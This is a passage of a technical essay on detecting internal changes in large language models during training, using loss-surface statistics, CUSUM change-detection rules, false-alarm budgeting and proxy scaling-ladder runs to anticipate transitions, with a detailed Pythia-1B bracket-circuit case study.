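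Without such a test, engineers would have to investigate odd readings by hand. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a new type of AI chip, lists a failure that wasted 0.4 days of training but took 11 days to diagnose. The cause was poor model and optimizer settings. Measuring three statistics 1,000 times each would give 3,000 readings per run. If one reading in 1,000 needed an 11-day investigation, the team would spend 33 days investigating.

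## Whether changes in geometry track changes inside the model

Most of the evidence that these statistics respond to internal change comes from very small models. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used refined LLCs to distinguish the attention heads of a two-layer model. Some small networks fit their training data long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) reports that changes in the LLC over training track when such networks begin to generalise.

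The most direct test in a pretrained language model is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun released in November 2026. They identified a mechanism in Pythia-1B through interventions alone, measured the geometry separately at all 154 public checkpoints, and checked whether the mechanism and the geometry changed together.

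### A circuit found without geometry

The task was to continue strings of nested brackets of four types, up to 16 deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A simple program can therefore solve the task with a stack of open brackets, and every intermediate value is known exactly. Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. Where a closing bracket came next, the finished model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

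The model has 144 components: eight attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its 16 layers. Ji and colleagues zeroed each component's output one at a time, then added components back to a stripped-down model until it recovered most of its performance. They used further tests to sort 26 components into five stages, from reading the current token to choosing the closing bracket. They then removed the directions in which the early layers seemed to store the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses this circuit, at least on these artificial strings.

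They defined a component's causal effect as the change in the model's predictions when the component's output is set to zero. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

### Measuring geometry where predictions survive

To measure the geometry, they replaced the ordinary loss with the KL divergence from each checkpoint's own predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, as the definition of the local learning coefficient (LLC) requires. They moved one component's weights at a time and scaled each move by the typical size of the weights in the matrix being moved.

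They also set limits within which a perturbed model still counted as the same model. Its predictions could differ from the original's by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, its loss by 0.1 nats and its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size. A perturbation had to stay within these limits at full, half and quarter strength.

Three of their measurements matter most here. The Fisher trace sums the curvature of the predictions over all of a component's weight directions. The count of constrained directions is the soft count described earlier. A direction adds about ½ to this count if its curvature is well above a threshold 1/s, and almost nothing if it is well below. The gain Fisher is the curvature in the single direction that scales the component's whole output up or down.

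The trace and the count respond to different changes in curvature. Suppose a component has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.0001, and s is 100, which gives a count of 0.50. If the first curvature triples, the trace triples but the count barely moves. If the second curvature instead rises to 0.1, the count nearly doubles to 0.95, while the trace rises by only 10%.

Pythia-1B's Fisher spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count has no natural threshold. Raising s tenfold, within the range used for the main results, roughly quadrupled the count. Ji and colleagues computed the count from Lanczos estimates of the spectrum for every component at every checkpoint. They also estimated how much the surface's departure from a quadratic shape would add, and at the largest s they tested, this correction was typically 0.03% of the total. Within the region, the LLC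 estimate therefore added almost nothing to what the Fisher spectrum already gave. This weakens the usual argument for the LLC, that it detects degeneracy that curvature misses.

### What moved together

The table gives median rank correlations between changes in each measurement and changes in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. A value of 1 means the two sets of changes have the same rank order, and 0 means no relation. These are partial correlations that control for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

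| Measurement | Own causal effect, all 144 components | Own causal effect, 26 circuit components | Median causal effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A component's trace correlated positively with its own effect for 97% of components, and a second batch of bracket strings gave similar values. However, the trace followed the median effect across the model almost exactly as well. The traces mostly rose and fell together, dropping by a typical factor of 9.4 and climbing again late in training. They still carried some component-specific information, since pairing a trace with the effect of another component chosen at random gave a correlation of only 0.26.

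A component's trace depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues traced the sources of change by building hybrid models, with some weights from one checkpoint and some from a later one. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in trace, compared with 35% for the layers before it and 44% for the rest of the model, mostly later layers. During the late rise in trace, the earlier layers typically accounted for the whole increase, while the component's own weights tended to lower the trace. An alarm on one head's trace could therefore lead engineers to inspect a head that did not cause the change.

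The count is specific to its component, but it tracked causal effect reasonably well only in the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47). It hardly tracked causal effect at all inside the circuit, where a monitoring team would most want it to work. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, like the first direction in the example.

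The gain Fisher has by far the best figures, but it is hardly a statistic of the loss surface. Its high correlation is unsurprising, because scaling an output slightly and deleting it are weak and strong forms of the same intervention. It may still be the paper's most practical result. Turning an output down by 5% ranked components almost the same way as the gain Fisher, and it needs only one forward pass per component. By the compute formula used earlier, doing this for 1,000 heads on a sixty-fourth of a batch every 1,000 steps would add about 0.5% to a run's compute, compared with 625% for separate LLC estimates. However, the effects are small, and the measurements used 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the formats used in training.

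### From artificial strings to natural text

Ji and colleagues also ranked the finished model's components by an LLC estimate and compared that ranking with the one by causal effect. They used a sampler that rejects bad steps, at settings where the estimate orders components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does. The rank correlation between the LLC estimate and causal effect was 0.64 on the artificial strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, the natural-text correlation was −0.18.

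The drop depends heavily on how distance in weight space is measured. With noise of the same absolute size added to every weight, instead of noise scaled to each matrix, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The natural text also contained only 177 closing brackets to score, against 5,493 in the artificial set, and nobody had identified the circuit the model uses on natural text. The 0.16 correlation therefore does not prove that geometry is uninformative on real text. But a seemingly technical choice of distance measure can determine whether the readings look useful, and a developer would have to make that choice without a known circuit to check it against.

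### How far the sampler wanders

The standard LLC sampler, SGLD, strayed much further from the checkpoint. For a single head, 160 steps at a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ add noise of about √(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.063 to each weight. Ji and colleagues ran chains on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, and the typical chain moved the weights by 4.8 times their usual size. When the sampler moved all the finished model's weights, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83 nats, so SGLD was sampling models that no longer worked.

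Those settings pulled the weights only very weakly towards the checkpoint, so the team also tried the reference software's standard settings. The weights still ended up three to seven times their usual size away from the checkpoint, and no chain finished inside the region. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, because the sampler's gradient steps were training the model on the small set of bracket strings.

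Pulling the chain more strongly toward the checkpoint doesn't fix the method. Keeping the weights within 5% of their usual size requires a localisation strength of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss gradient hardly affects where the chain goes. The draws then come from the prior, which is random noise around the checkpoint, so a few random perturbations would give the same curvature reading without a chain.

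This criticism may not apply equally to all earlier work. By the same arithmetic, the chains that Urdshals and colleagues ran on Pythia-6.9B moved each weight by about 0.017 before any rescaling, which is close to the size of a typical weight. The settings for the 9-billion-parameter reward model were tighter, with a pull that limits the noise to about 0.0045 per weight.

Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland had already acknowledged part of the problem in *From Global to Local*. They cite a proof that an unadjusted Langevin sampler diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, as it does in deep linear networks with more than one layer. They argue that the sampler only needs to explore the neighbourhood of the checkpoint correctly, not the whole surface, and that it recovers known LLCs in deep linear networks. This is a reasonable defence of the estimator in principle,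 but it does not show that chains in a pretrained language model stay in the neighbourhood.

### Evidence in the sampler's favour

The wandering sampler detected one thing that the local measurements missed. Solving the bracket task requires the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. At each checkpoint, Ji and colleagues tested how accurately a linear function could read this distance from the model's activations. Across training, the typical component's SGLD estimate had a partial correlation of 0.46 with the accuracy of that readout. The corresponding correlations were −0.23 for the Fisher trace, 0.09 for the count and 0.13 for the gain Fisher.

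So large perturbations may carry information about what a model has learned. But the 0.46 figure comes from comparing levels over the whole run. A monitor would have to detect changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and for those the figure was 0.02.

The SGLD estimate for the whole model was even less useful because it was nearly an inverted copy of the loss curve, which a developer already has. The correlation between the two was −0.99. This makes sense if nearly every draw is a model so damaged that its loss is 9 or 10 nats, because the estimate is then roughly a constant minus the current loss. However, this relationship explained much less of the variation after step 2,000.

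Attempts to predict the LLC provide a different kind of support. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet studied small models that had learned one of two algorithms for judging whether brackets balance. One algorithm checks the nesting, and the other only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet designed two changes to the data, each meant to raise the LLC of one algorithm. The first worked as planned. The second lowered the LLC of both algorithms, but it lowered the target's less, so the gap between them still moved in the intended direction. The LLC therefore clearly responds to which algorithm a model uses, but even its developers got the sign of one effect wrong in a toy problem.

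### A toy network with a known jump

A forum post describes a test in an even simpler setting, a network with one hidden layer that squeezes several features into two dimensions. The aim was to use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to detect a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random moments in the same run.

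But only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean jump. The features appeared early, around step 700, while the LLC responded to the later jump in rank. The author then changed how sparse the features were to get a network with no transition. In that network, the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting.

The post concludes that LLC drift does not track circuit formation, which seems right for total drift. But Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the curve to mark their stages, and plateaus could still be informative even if a large drift can occur without a transition. The variation between runs is more worrying, because a frontier developer trains its largest model once.

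### What a reading could tell a developer

A team may be able to use the Fisher trace to detect that something in the model has changed. The components' traces move together so closely that measuring a handful would probably be enough. The team would learn that causal effects were shifting across the model, but very little about where.

Locating the change requires a measurement specific to its component, such as the count or a small change in gain. Both can miss a group of components that do the same job. At step 32,000 of Pythia-1B's training, removing all eight first-layer heads reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right closing bracket and a wrong one by 2.80. The reductions from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08, because the other heads could compensate for the missing one. The summed Fisher traces of the eight heads did not follow their joint effect either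 (0.03). Barez and colleagues describe a related difficulty in which many heads can each develop gradually while their combined effect appears abruptly, so a sharp bend may not appear in any single head's curve.

Researchers cannot yet tell from any of these readings what the model has become able to do. Internal changes can come before a new ability, as in a language model cited by Barez and colleagues, where attention to grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Internal changes can also continue long after the ability has settled. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learned agreement early, using a diffuse collection of neurons, and the circuit kept changing after the model's behaviour had stabilised. Two attention heads controlled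 agreement early in training, and a different head took over later.

The bracket circuit changed similarly. Between step 32,000 and the end of training, the joint effect of the eight first-layer heads fell from 2.80 to 1.56, while the model's score gap on the task went from 3.55 to 3.54. A monitor that detected this change would have correctly identified a change inside the model, but a developer would have been wrong to take it as a sign of new bracket-matching ability.

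## Deciding when a change in the statistics counts as an alarm

Structural statistics vary from one checkpoint to the next even when nothing important changes inside the model. The team therefore needs a rule, set before the run starts, for how large a change must be and how long it must last to require a response. Most research papers do not need such a rule because they study runs that have already finished.

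### Finished curves and live ones

The plateau rule, as Hoogland and colleagues applied it, needs a finished curve because its smoothing uses later readings. *Leap+Verify* (2026) notes that other researchers detected phases of training with compute-heavy Hessian calculations or by analysing the weights afterwards. Statisticians call detecting changes in a completed record offline change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the live alternative, which aims to detect a change as soon as possible using only the readings so far.

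### The cumulative sum rule

The simplest live rule is the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, which gives an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. It ignores all earlier readings, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting shift. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)),  W_0 = 0

Here x_n is the nth reading, and ℓ is the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is after the change than before it. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. ℓ is negative on average before the change, which keeps W near zero, and positive on average afterward, which makes W climb.

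Suppose the team expresses each reading as a number of standard deviations above its expected value, the readings follow a normal distribution, and the team wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Then ℓ(x) = x − ½, and readings of 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give W values of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. None of these readings is remarkable alone, but if later ones keep averaging about 1, W will grow by about ½ per reading.

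A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Setting b = log(1/α) keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below α per reading, and the average delay is then roughly

log(1/α) / D

where D is the average of ℓ after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. The table gives the resulting delays for two false-alarm rates.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Delay at 1 false alarm per 1,000 readings | Delay at 1 per 144,000 readings |
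|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 readings | 95 readings |
| 1 | 14 readings | 24 readings |
| 2 | 3.5 readings | 6 readings |
| 3 | 1.5 readings | 2.6 readings |

With a reading every 1,000 steps and batches of 25 million tokens, a delay of 14 readings amounts to 350 billion tokens of further training.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, too small to see in a plot of the data. The shift happened at reading 500, and CUSUM with b = 2 detected it 60 readings later. With b = 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but would also have given a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, since the average for such a small shift at b = 2 is roughly 200 readings.

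These formulas assume independent readings, but neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training. An error in one reading is therefore likely to recur in the next, and W can then climb by chance. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* allows for this by resampling its checkpoints in blocks of 16 when it estimates uncertainty. A monitoring team would probably have to set its threshold by trying the rule on earlier runs.

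### False alarms across many components

Suppose a team monitors the 144 components of Pythia-1B separately and takes 1,000 readings of each. If each reading has a 0.1% chance of passing the limit by accident, the expected number of false alarms is

144 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 144

If the errors are independent, about 13% of checkpoints will have at least one false alarm. Correlation leaves the expected total number of false alarms at 144 but concentrates them in fewer checkpoints. If all the components always triggered false alarms together, the team would expect a single checkpoint with 144 of them, which is much easier to deal with.

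Pythia-1B's components are somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. The typical pair of Fisher traces had a rank correlation of 0.91 over training, so false alarms based on raw traces would cluster heavily. But this correlation mostly reflects a trend shared across the model. Once the team subtracts that trend, the remaining errors could be much closer to independent.

If ten real changes also set off alarms, 94% of all the alarms would still be false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) calls the expected value of this proportion the false discovery rate, and distinguishes it from the probability of at least one false alarm and from the expected number of false alarms. Stricter limits on false alarms usually slow detection. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a rule that controls the false discovery rate can have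 a threshold that rises over time, so changes late in the run take much longer to detect. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of a false alarm, instead of the average time until one, often lengthens the delay. For a developer, the most practical limit may be the number of false alarms its staff can investigate during a run.

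To expect only one false alarm per run, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate per reading from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 144,000. This raises the limit for a single reading from 3.1 to about 4.3 standard deviations. The chance that one reading detects a real jump of 4 standard deviations in one component then falls from 82% to 36%. With CUSUM, the lower false-alarm rate instead means longer detection delays, shown in the last column of the table.

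Averaging all 144 components into one series also brings the expected number down to one, without a stricter limit. This works well for changes that affect the whole model. If the errors are independent, averaging makes them twelve times smaller, so a shift of half a standard deviation in every component moves the average by 6 of its own standard deviations. But a jump of 4 standard deviations in a single component moves the average by only a third of the average's standard deviation, and the chance of detecting it in one reading is about 0.3%. Averaging also helps much less if the errors are strongly correlated. A team could base its alarm on the average and use the component readings only to look for the source, but it would miss most changes confined to one attention head.

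### Ordinary events that move the statistics

Both rules need to know what normal readings look like, and ordinary events during a run keep changing that.

| Event | Effect on the readings | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate decay | Sharpness rises with the stability limit | Divide sharpness by the current limit |
| Batch-size change | Curvature moves to a new level | Keep the measurement batch fixed and start a new baseline |
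| New data mixture | The model adapts to different text | Measure on fixed texts and compare with a short run on the old mixture |
| Restart | New hardware or settings can alter the arithmetic | Measure the same checkpoint before and after |
| Loss spike | A few readings are extreme | Cap each reading's contribution to W and require the change to outlast the spike |
| Weight growth | Gradients and curvature shrink in normalised layers | Scale perturbations to the current size of the weights |

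Dividing by the stability limit helps only while the run stays near that limit. Kalra and colleagues' small language model stayed near it while the learning rate was constant.

Gradient readings need a different correction. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubling late in the run. This happens because the learning-rate schedule and weight decay interact with normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's output to a standard size. In the affected layers, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm tends towards a value proportional to √(λ/η), where λ is the weight decay and η the learning rate. Cutting η to a tenth would therefore eventually multiply the ratio by about 3.2. Defazio's remedy, as described in *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), is to lower the weight decay in step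 with the learning rate. This changes the training, so a team that only wants a cleaner reading could divide by the predicted ratio instead.

When a layer's output is normalised, doubling all the layer's weights does not change the model's predictions, but it halves the gradient and quarters the curvature. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) adds that a layer's effective learning rate falls as its weights grow, so the growth also changes later training.

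Ji and colleagues corrected for some of this in Pythia-1B, but their methods need a finished run. They scaled their perturbations by the size of the weights at the final checkpoint, and used regressions over the whole run to control for the loss, weight size and training step. With these controls, the typical correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect fell from 0.59 to 0.15 when they compared levels instead of changes between checkpoints. A monitoring team that skipped the correction would have trusted its readings too much.

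Deliberate changes to the training settings can set off a sensitive monitor immediately. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers switched a small image model to very small batches partway through training. After 25 batches, a logarithmic statistic of its internal representations was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in an unchanged run, while the loss differed by only 0.06, within its normal noise. The early difference preceded an improvement in accuracy, so it was not a sign of trouble. The paper reports that the detection thresholds were chosen afterwards and that each condition was run only once.

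New data can have a similar effect. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks the widest gap in a ranked set of values from the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. After the training data changed at step 17,800, the widest gap moved from between the third and fourth values to between the second and third. The paper counts such a move as itself a phase transition, but a monitoring team would want to know whether the model would have changed without the new data.

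A control branch could help determine whether a planned change in training caused a shift in the statistics. The team would save a checkpoint just before the change, train a copy for 1,000 steps with the old settings, and compare its readings with those from the main run. Each branch would add 0.1% to the compute of a million-step run, and the same method would work for changes to the batch size or learning rate.

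### Two published criteria

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, look for transitions in the text a model generates. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, classify checkpoints by how their representations of documents change from layer to layer. The table lists both methods alongside the plateau rule.

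| Criterion | Model | Transition | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateaus in the LLC (Hoogland and colleagues) | 3.4 million parameters | Steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 of 50,000 | Learned common short sequences, then formed induction heads |
| Cusps in word statistics (Hong and Hong) | 3.6 million parameters | Epochs 230–250 of 600 | Went from fragments to whole words |
| Most deep-layer states in a set region (Song and colleagues) | 1.4 billion parameters | Between steps 256 and 512 of 143,000 | Began to represent documents as finished models do |

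Hong and Hong trained a model on Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 tokens and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epoch 250, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The word "you" became common as the fragments "y" and "yo" declined. The loss curves did not show these changes.

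Their main statistic is weak evidence that the model reorganised. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words it started near 1 and ended below 1, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and ended near 1. They interpret this as a reorganisation of the model. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones, so it would change in the same way whenever a model went from mostly wrong to mostly right. The share of correct words would be a simpler test and would contain much of the same information. They also identified the transition from finished curves averaged over five runs, whereas a frontier developer has only one run.

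Song and colleagues come closer to a rule that could be applied during training. They passed 96 long documents through each network and computed two numbers per layer. One measures how far a document's average representation lies from that of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The other measures how many directions that variation occupies. They mapped where these numbers fall in the deeper layers of eight trained models and 156 networks with random weights. A checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B counts as trained if more than half of its deep-layer points fall in the trained models' region.

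This map exists before the run starts, and a reading requires only forward passes. At 2,048 tokens per document, a reading takes less than 0.3% of the compute of one training step with a 25-million-token batch. However, the rule misclassified the untrained network at step 0, where 89% of the points already fell in the trained region. Song and colleagues corrected this with a second measure, which showed that the representations were still drifting steadily from layer to layer. The rule is also of little use after the first 0.4% of the run, because all the finished models occupy the same region.

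Most of the reported transitions come early in training. Pythia-1.4B had trained on about a billion tokens by step 512, and the two-layer model had formed its induction heads after 1.7 billion. If the timing depends on the number of tokens, a run with batches of 25 million tokens would pass both points within 70 steps, and a monitor that takes its first reading at step 1,000 would miss them. Extra readings at powers of two from step 1 to step 512 would take little compute. But a sequential rule needs a period of normal readings for comparison, and the statistics are not stable in the first few hundred steps.

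### Detecting departures from a forecast

Later in training the problem is the opposite. The LLC of the larger Pythia models rose smoothly, so there were no plateaus for a plateau rule to detect. On a smooth curve, a rule can only flag departures from a forecast.

The best example so far concerns the loss. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When they divided each loss curve by its final value and plotted it against the share of training completed, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. In their first 1.8-billion-parameter run, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a new allocation of chips. They traced the problem to a numerical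 fault in the loss code that occurred only at certain microbatch sizes. After they fixed it and resumed from an earlier point, the loss followed the forecast closely.

For such a forecast to work, the small and large runs must share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and an optimizer timescale:

τ = B / (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens and D the total number of training tokens. With B at 25 million, D at 25 trillion, η at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ at 0.1, τ is about 0.033. Doubling the batch size partway through doubles τ from then on, unless the team also adjusts η or λ. The small run would have to include the same change at the same stage.

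The forecast also needs a scale, because nobody knows the final loss during the run. Bergsma and colleagues chose the value that best aligned the large model's curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training. A team using this method could not judge the first half of a run until that half was over. The team could instead extrapolate the final loss from smaller models.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a way to set the tolerance. It compares differences between model sizes with differences between runs of the same size that start from different random seeds. This requires several small runs at each size. In the image-generating models of *Abra* (2026), the curves for different sizes agreed to within the variation between seeds only after about the first 15% of training, so a forecast of this kind is least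 reliable early in training, when most of the known transitions happen.

Some departures from a good forecast have ordinary causes. Bergsma and colleagues found that their curves at 20 tokens per parameter differed slightly at the start, which they attribute to different warmup lengths. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss improved more than forecast late in training, while their loss on held-out data followed the forecast. A monitor should therefore measure loss on held-out text.

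Even a small error in the forecast would cause CUSUM to raise an alarm. With the rule ℓ(x) = x − ½, a forecast that is too low by 0.7 standard deviations adds 0.2 to W at every reading, so W passes the threshold of 6.9 after about 35 readings although nothing has happened. The team could reduce these false alarms by tuning the rule to larger shifts, but it would then miss smaller ones.

Before using this method for structural monitoring, a team would have to show that small runs forecast the LLC or the sharpness as well as they forecast the loss. Even then, the alarm would not go off for a transition that the small model went through at the same stage, because the forecast would already include it. An alarm would mean that the large run had departed from the small one, whether because of a fault, mismatched settings or a mechanism that forms only in larger models.

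## Using small training runs to anticipate transitions in a large one

Frequent structural readings are practical for a short part of a large run but not for all of it, so it would help to know roughly when to expect a transition. A team could train several small models with the recipe planned for the large one, take frequent readings throughout, and fit how the point in training at which each transition occurs changes with model size. The team could then extrapolate that trend to predict when each transition will occur in the large run, and take frequent readings only around those points.

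Researchers call the small training runs proxy runs, and they call a series of them at increasing model sizes a scaling ladder. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models in a ladder should normally share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in parameter count and amount of training data.

A ladder of small training runs takes little compute. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, a model with a hundredth of the parameters takes a ten-thousandth of the compute to train. Dense measurement adds to this. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 33 times as long measuring their two-layer model as training it. At that ratio, training and measuring the small model would still use only about 0.3% of the large run's compute.

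### Keeping the recipe the same

In a standard setup, the best learning rate falls as the model gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model works badly on a large one. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, rescales the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. With Adam, for example, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the internal weight matrices. Developers can tune a small model and use its settings to train a larger one. *Towards Guided Descent* describes a transfer from 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters, in which tuning used 7% of the compute for pretraining.

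μP does not guarantee transfer across batch sizes or training lengths, and the large model in a ladder trains on far more tokens. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) corrects for length with a cube-root rule, under which a run 1,000 times longer uses a tenth of the peak learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) combines such corrections in one set of rules.

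These rules carry over efficient training settings but may not preserve the timing of internal changes. The evidence for curvature is somewhat encouraging. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Noci and colleagues that curvature behaves consistently across model sizes under such parametrisations. Loss curves provide a simple check. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* reports that when normalised curves from different model sizes fail to match, the learning rate or data may be badly scaled. In that case, a team has little reason to trust the transition times predicted from its small runs.

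Small models also need much more tuning than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss trends to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They could not fit a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A trend was visible with 64 combinations, but it was accurate only with 256. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, but Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation still compounds small errors.

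Data order is harder to hold constant. If a developer adds more mathematics 60% of the way through a run of 25 trillion tokens, the change comes at 15 trillion tokens. A proxy run can make the same change at 60% of its own training, but it is too short to reach 15 trillion tokens. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they are all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, but this means the smallest model is trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25.

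### Steps, tokens or loss

To compare transitions across model sizes, the team also needs a common measure of training progress, which could be optimizer steps, tokens, or loss. A larger model usually reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so if a transition happens at the same loss at every model size, it should come after fewer tokens in a larger model.

The best direct test concerns induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters at many batch sizes and text lengths, and added public Pythia checkpoints of up to 7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they measured how strongly the best head attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They dated the transition at the first bend in that curve. The number of steps before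 it was roughly

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is their length in tokens. Model size had no significant effect.

Doubling the number of texts per batch makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, so the right measure of training progress for predicting when they form lies between steps and tokens. Loss would be a poor measure because larger models have a lower loss at the same step, but their induction heads form no earlier.

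Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and two extra random seeds at six of the settings put the transition at similar points in training. This is impressive, although a correlation over such a wide range (500 to 2 million tokens per step) can be high even when individual predictions are well off. Aoyama and colleagues also say the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is only about two.

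For batches of 25 million tokens made up of 8,192-token texts, the formula predicts the transition at about 2.8 billion tokens, or step 110. That batch is 12 times larger than any tested. The timing of other transitions may depend on a different measure of training progress, so a team would have to try each measure on its small runs and keep the one that makes the timing most regular.

### A worked extrapolation

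Suppose a team trains three models, with 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion parameters, and finds the same transition in each. Each model trains on 200 tokens per parameter, in batches of 1 million tokens. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Parameters | Tokens at the transition | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 4.0 billion | measured |
| 300 million | 2.5 billion | measured |
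| 3 billion | 1.6 billion | measured |
| 30 billion | 1.0 billion, predicted | 0.44–2.3 billion |
| 300 billion | 0.63 billion, predicted | 0.21–1.9 billion |

The measurements fit a power law, in which N is the number of parameters:

tokens = 2.5 billion × (N / 300 million)^−0.2

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the token count by 0.63. To get the ranges, suppose that repeated runs of one size scatter by σ = 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the token count, or about 26%. The standard error of a prediction is then

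σ √(1 + 1/3 + x²/2)

where x is the number of tenfold steps from the middle model. The 1 stands for the large run's own random variation, 1/3 for the uncertain average of three measurements, and x²/2 for the uncertain slope. For the 300-billion-parameter model, x is 3 and the 95% range spans a factor of 3 in each direction. Ten runs at every size would narrow this to a factor of 1.7. Even a perfectly known trend would leave a factor of 1.6, because the developer trains the large model only once.

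These ranges assume that the power law continues. If the transition stopped moving above 3 billion parameters, it would occur at 1.6 billion tokens in every larger model, and three data points are too few to rule that out.

Batch size matters more than any of this. If the large run uses batches of 25 million tokens and the transition responds to batch size as induction heads do, the predicted transition point moves from 0.63 billion to 4.8 billion tokens, a factor of 7.6, which puts it outside the original range. Allowing the same factor of 3 on either side, the team should look for the transition between steps 65 and 570.

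Estimating the LLC every 10 steps in that window would take about as much compute as 320 training steps, or 0.03% of a million-step run. Doing so throughout the run would add over 60% to its compute.

### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

Final loss extrapolates well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute, and the model's pass rate on part of a coding benchmark from runs with at most a thousandth. Will Held and the Marin community describe a more recent example, the open scaling ladder Delphi, in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). The card for one Delphi model, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, reports a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The team registered the forecast in advance, used 300 times less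 compute than the run itself, and came within 0.2%.

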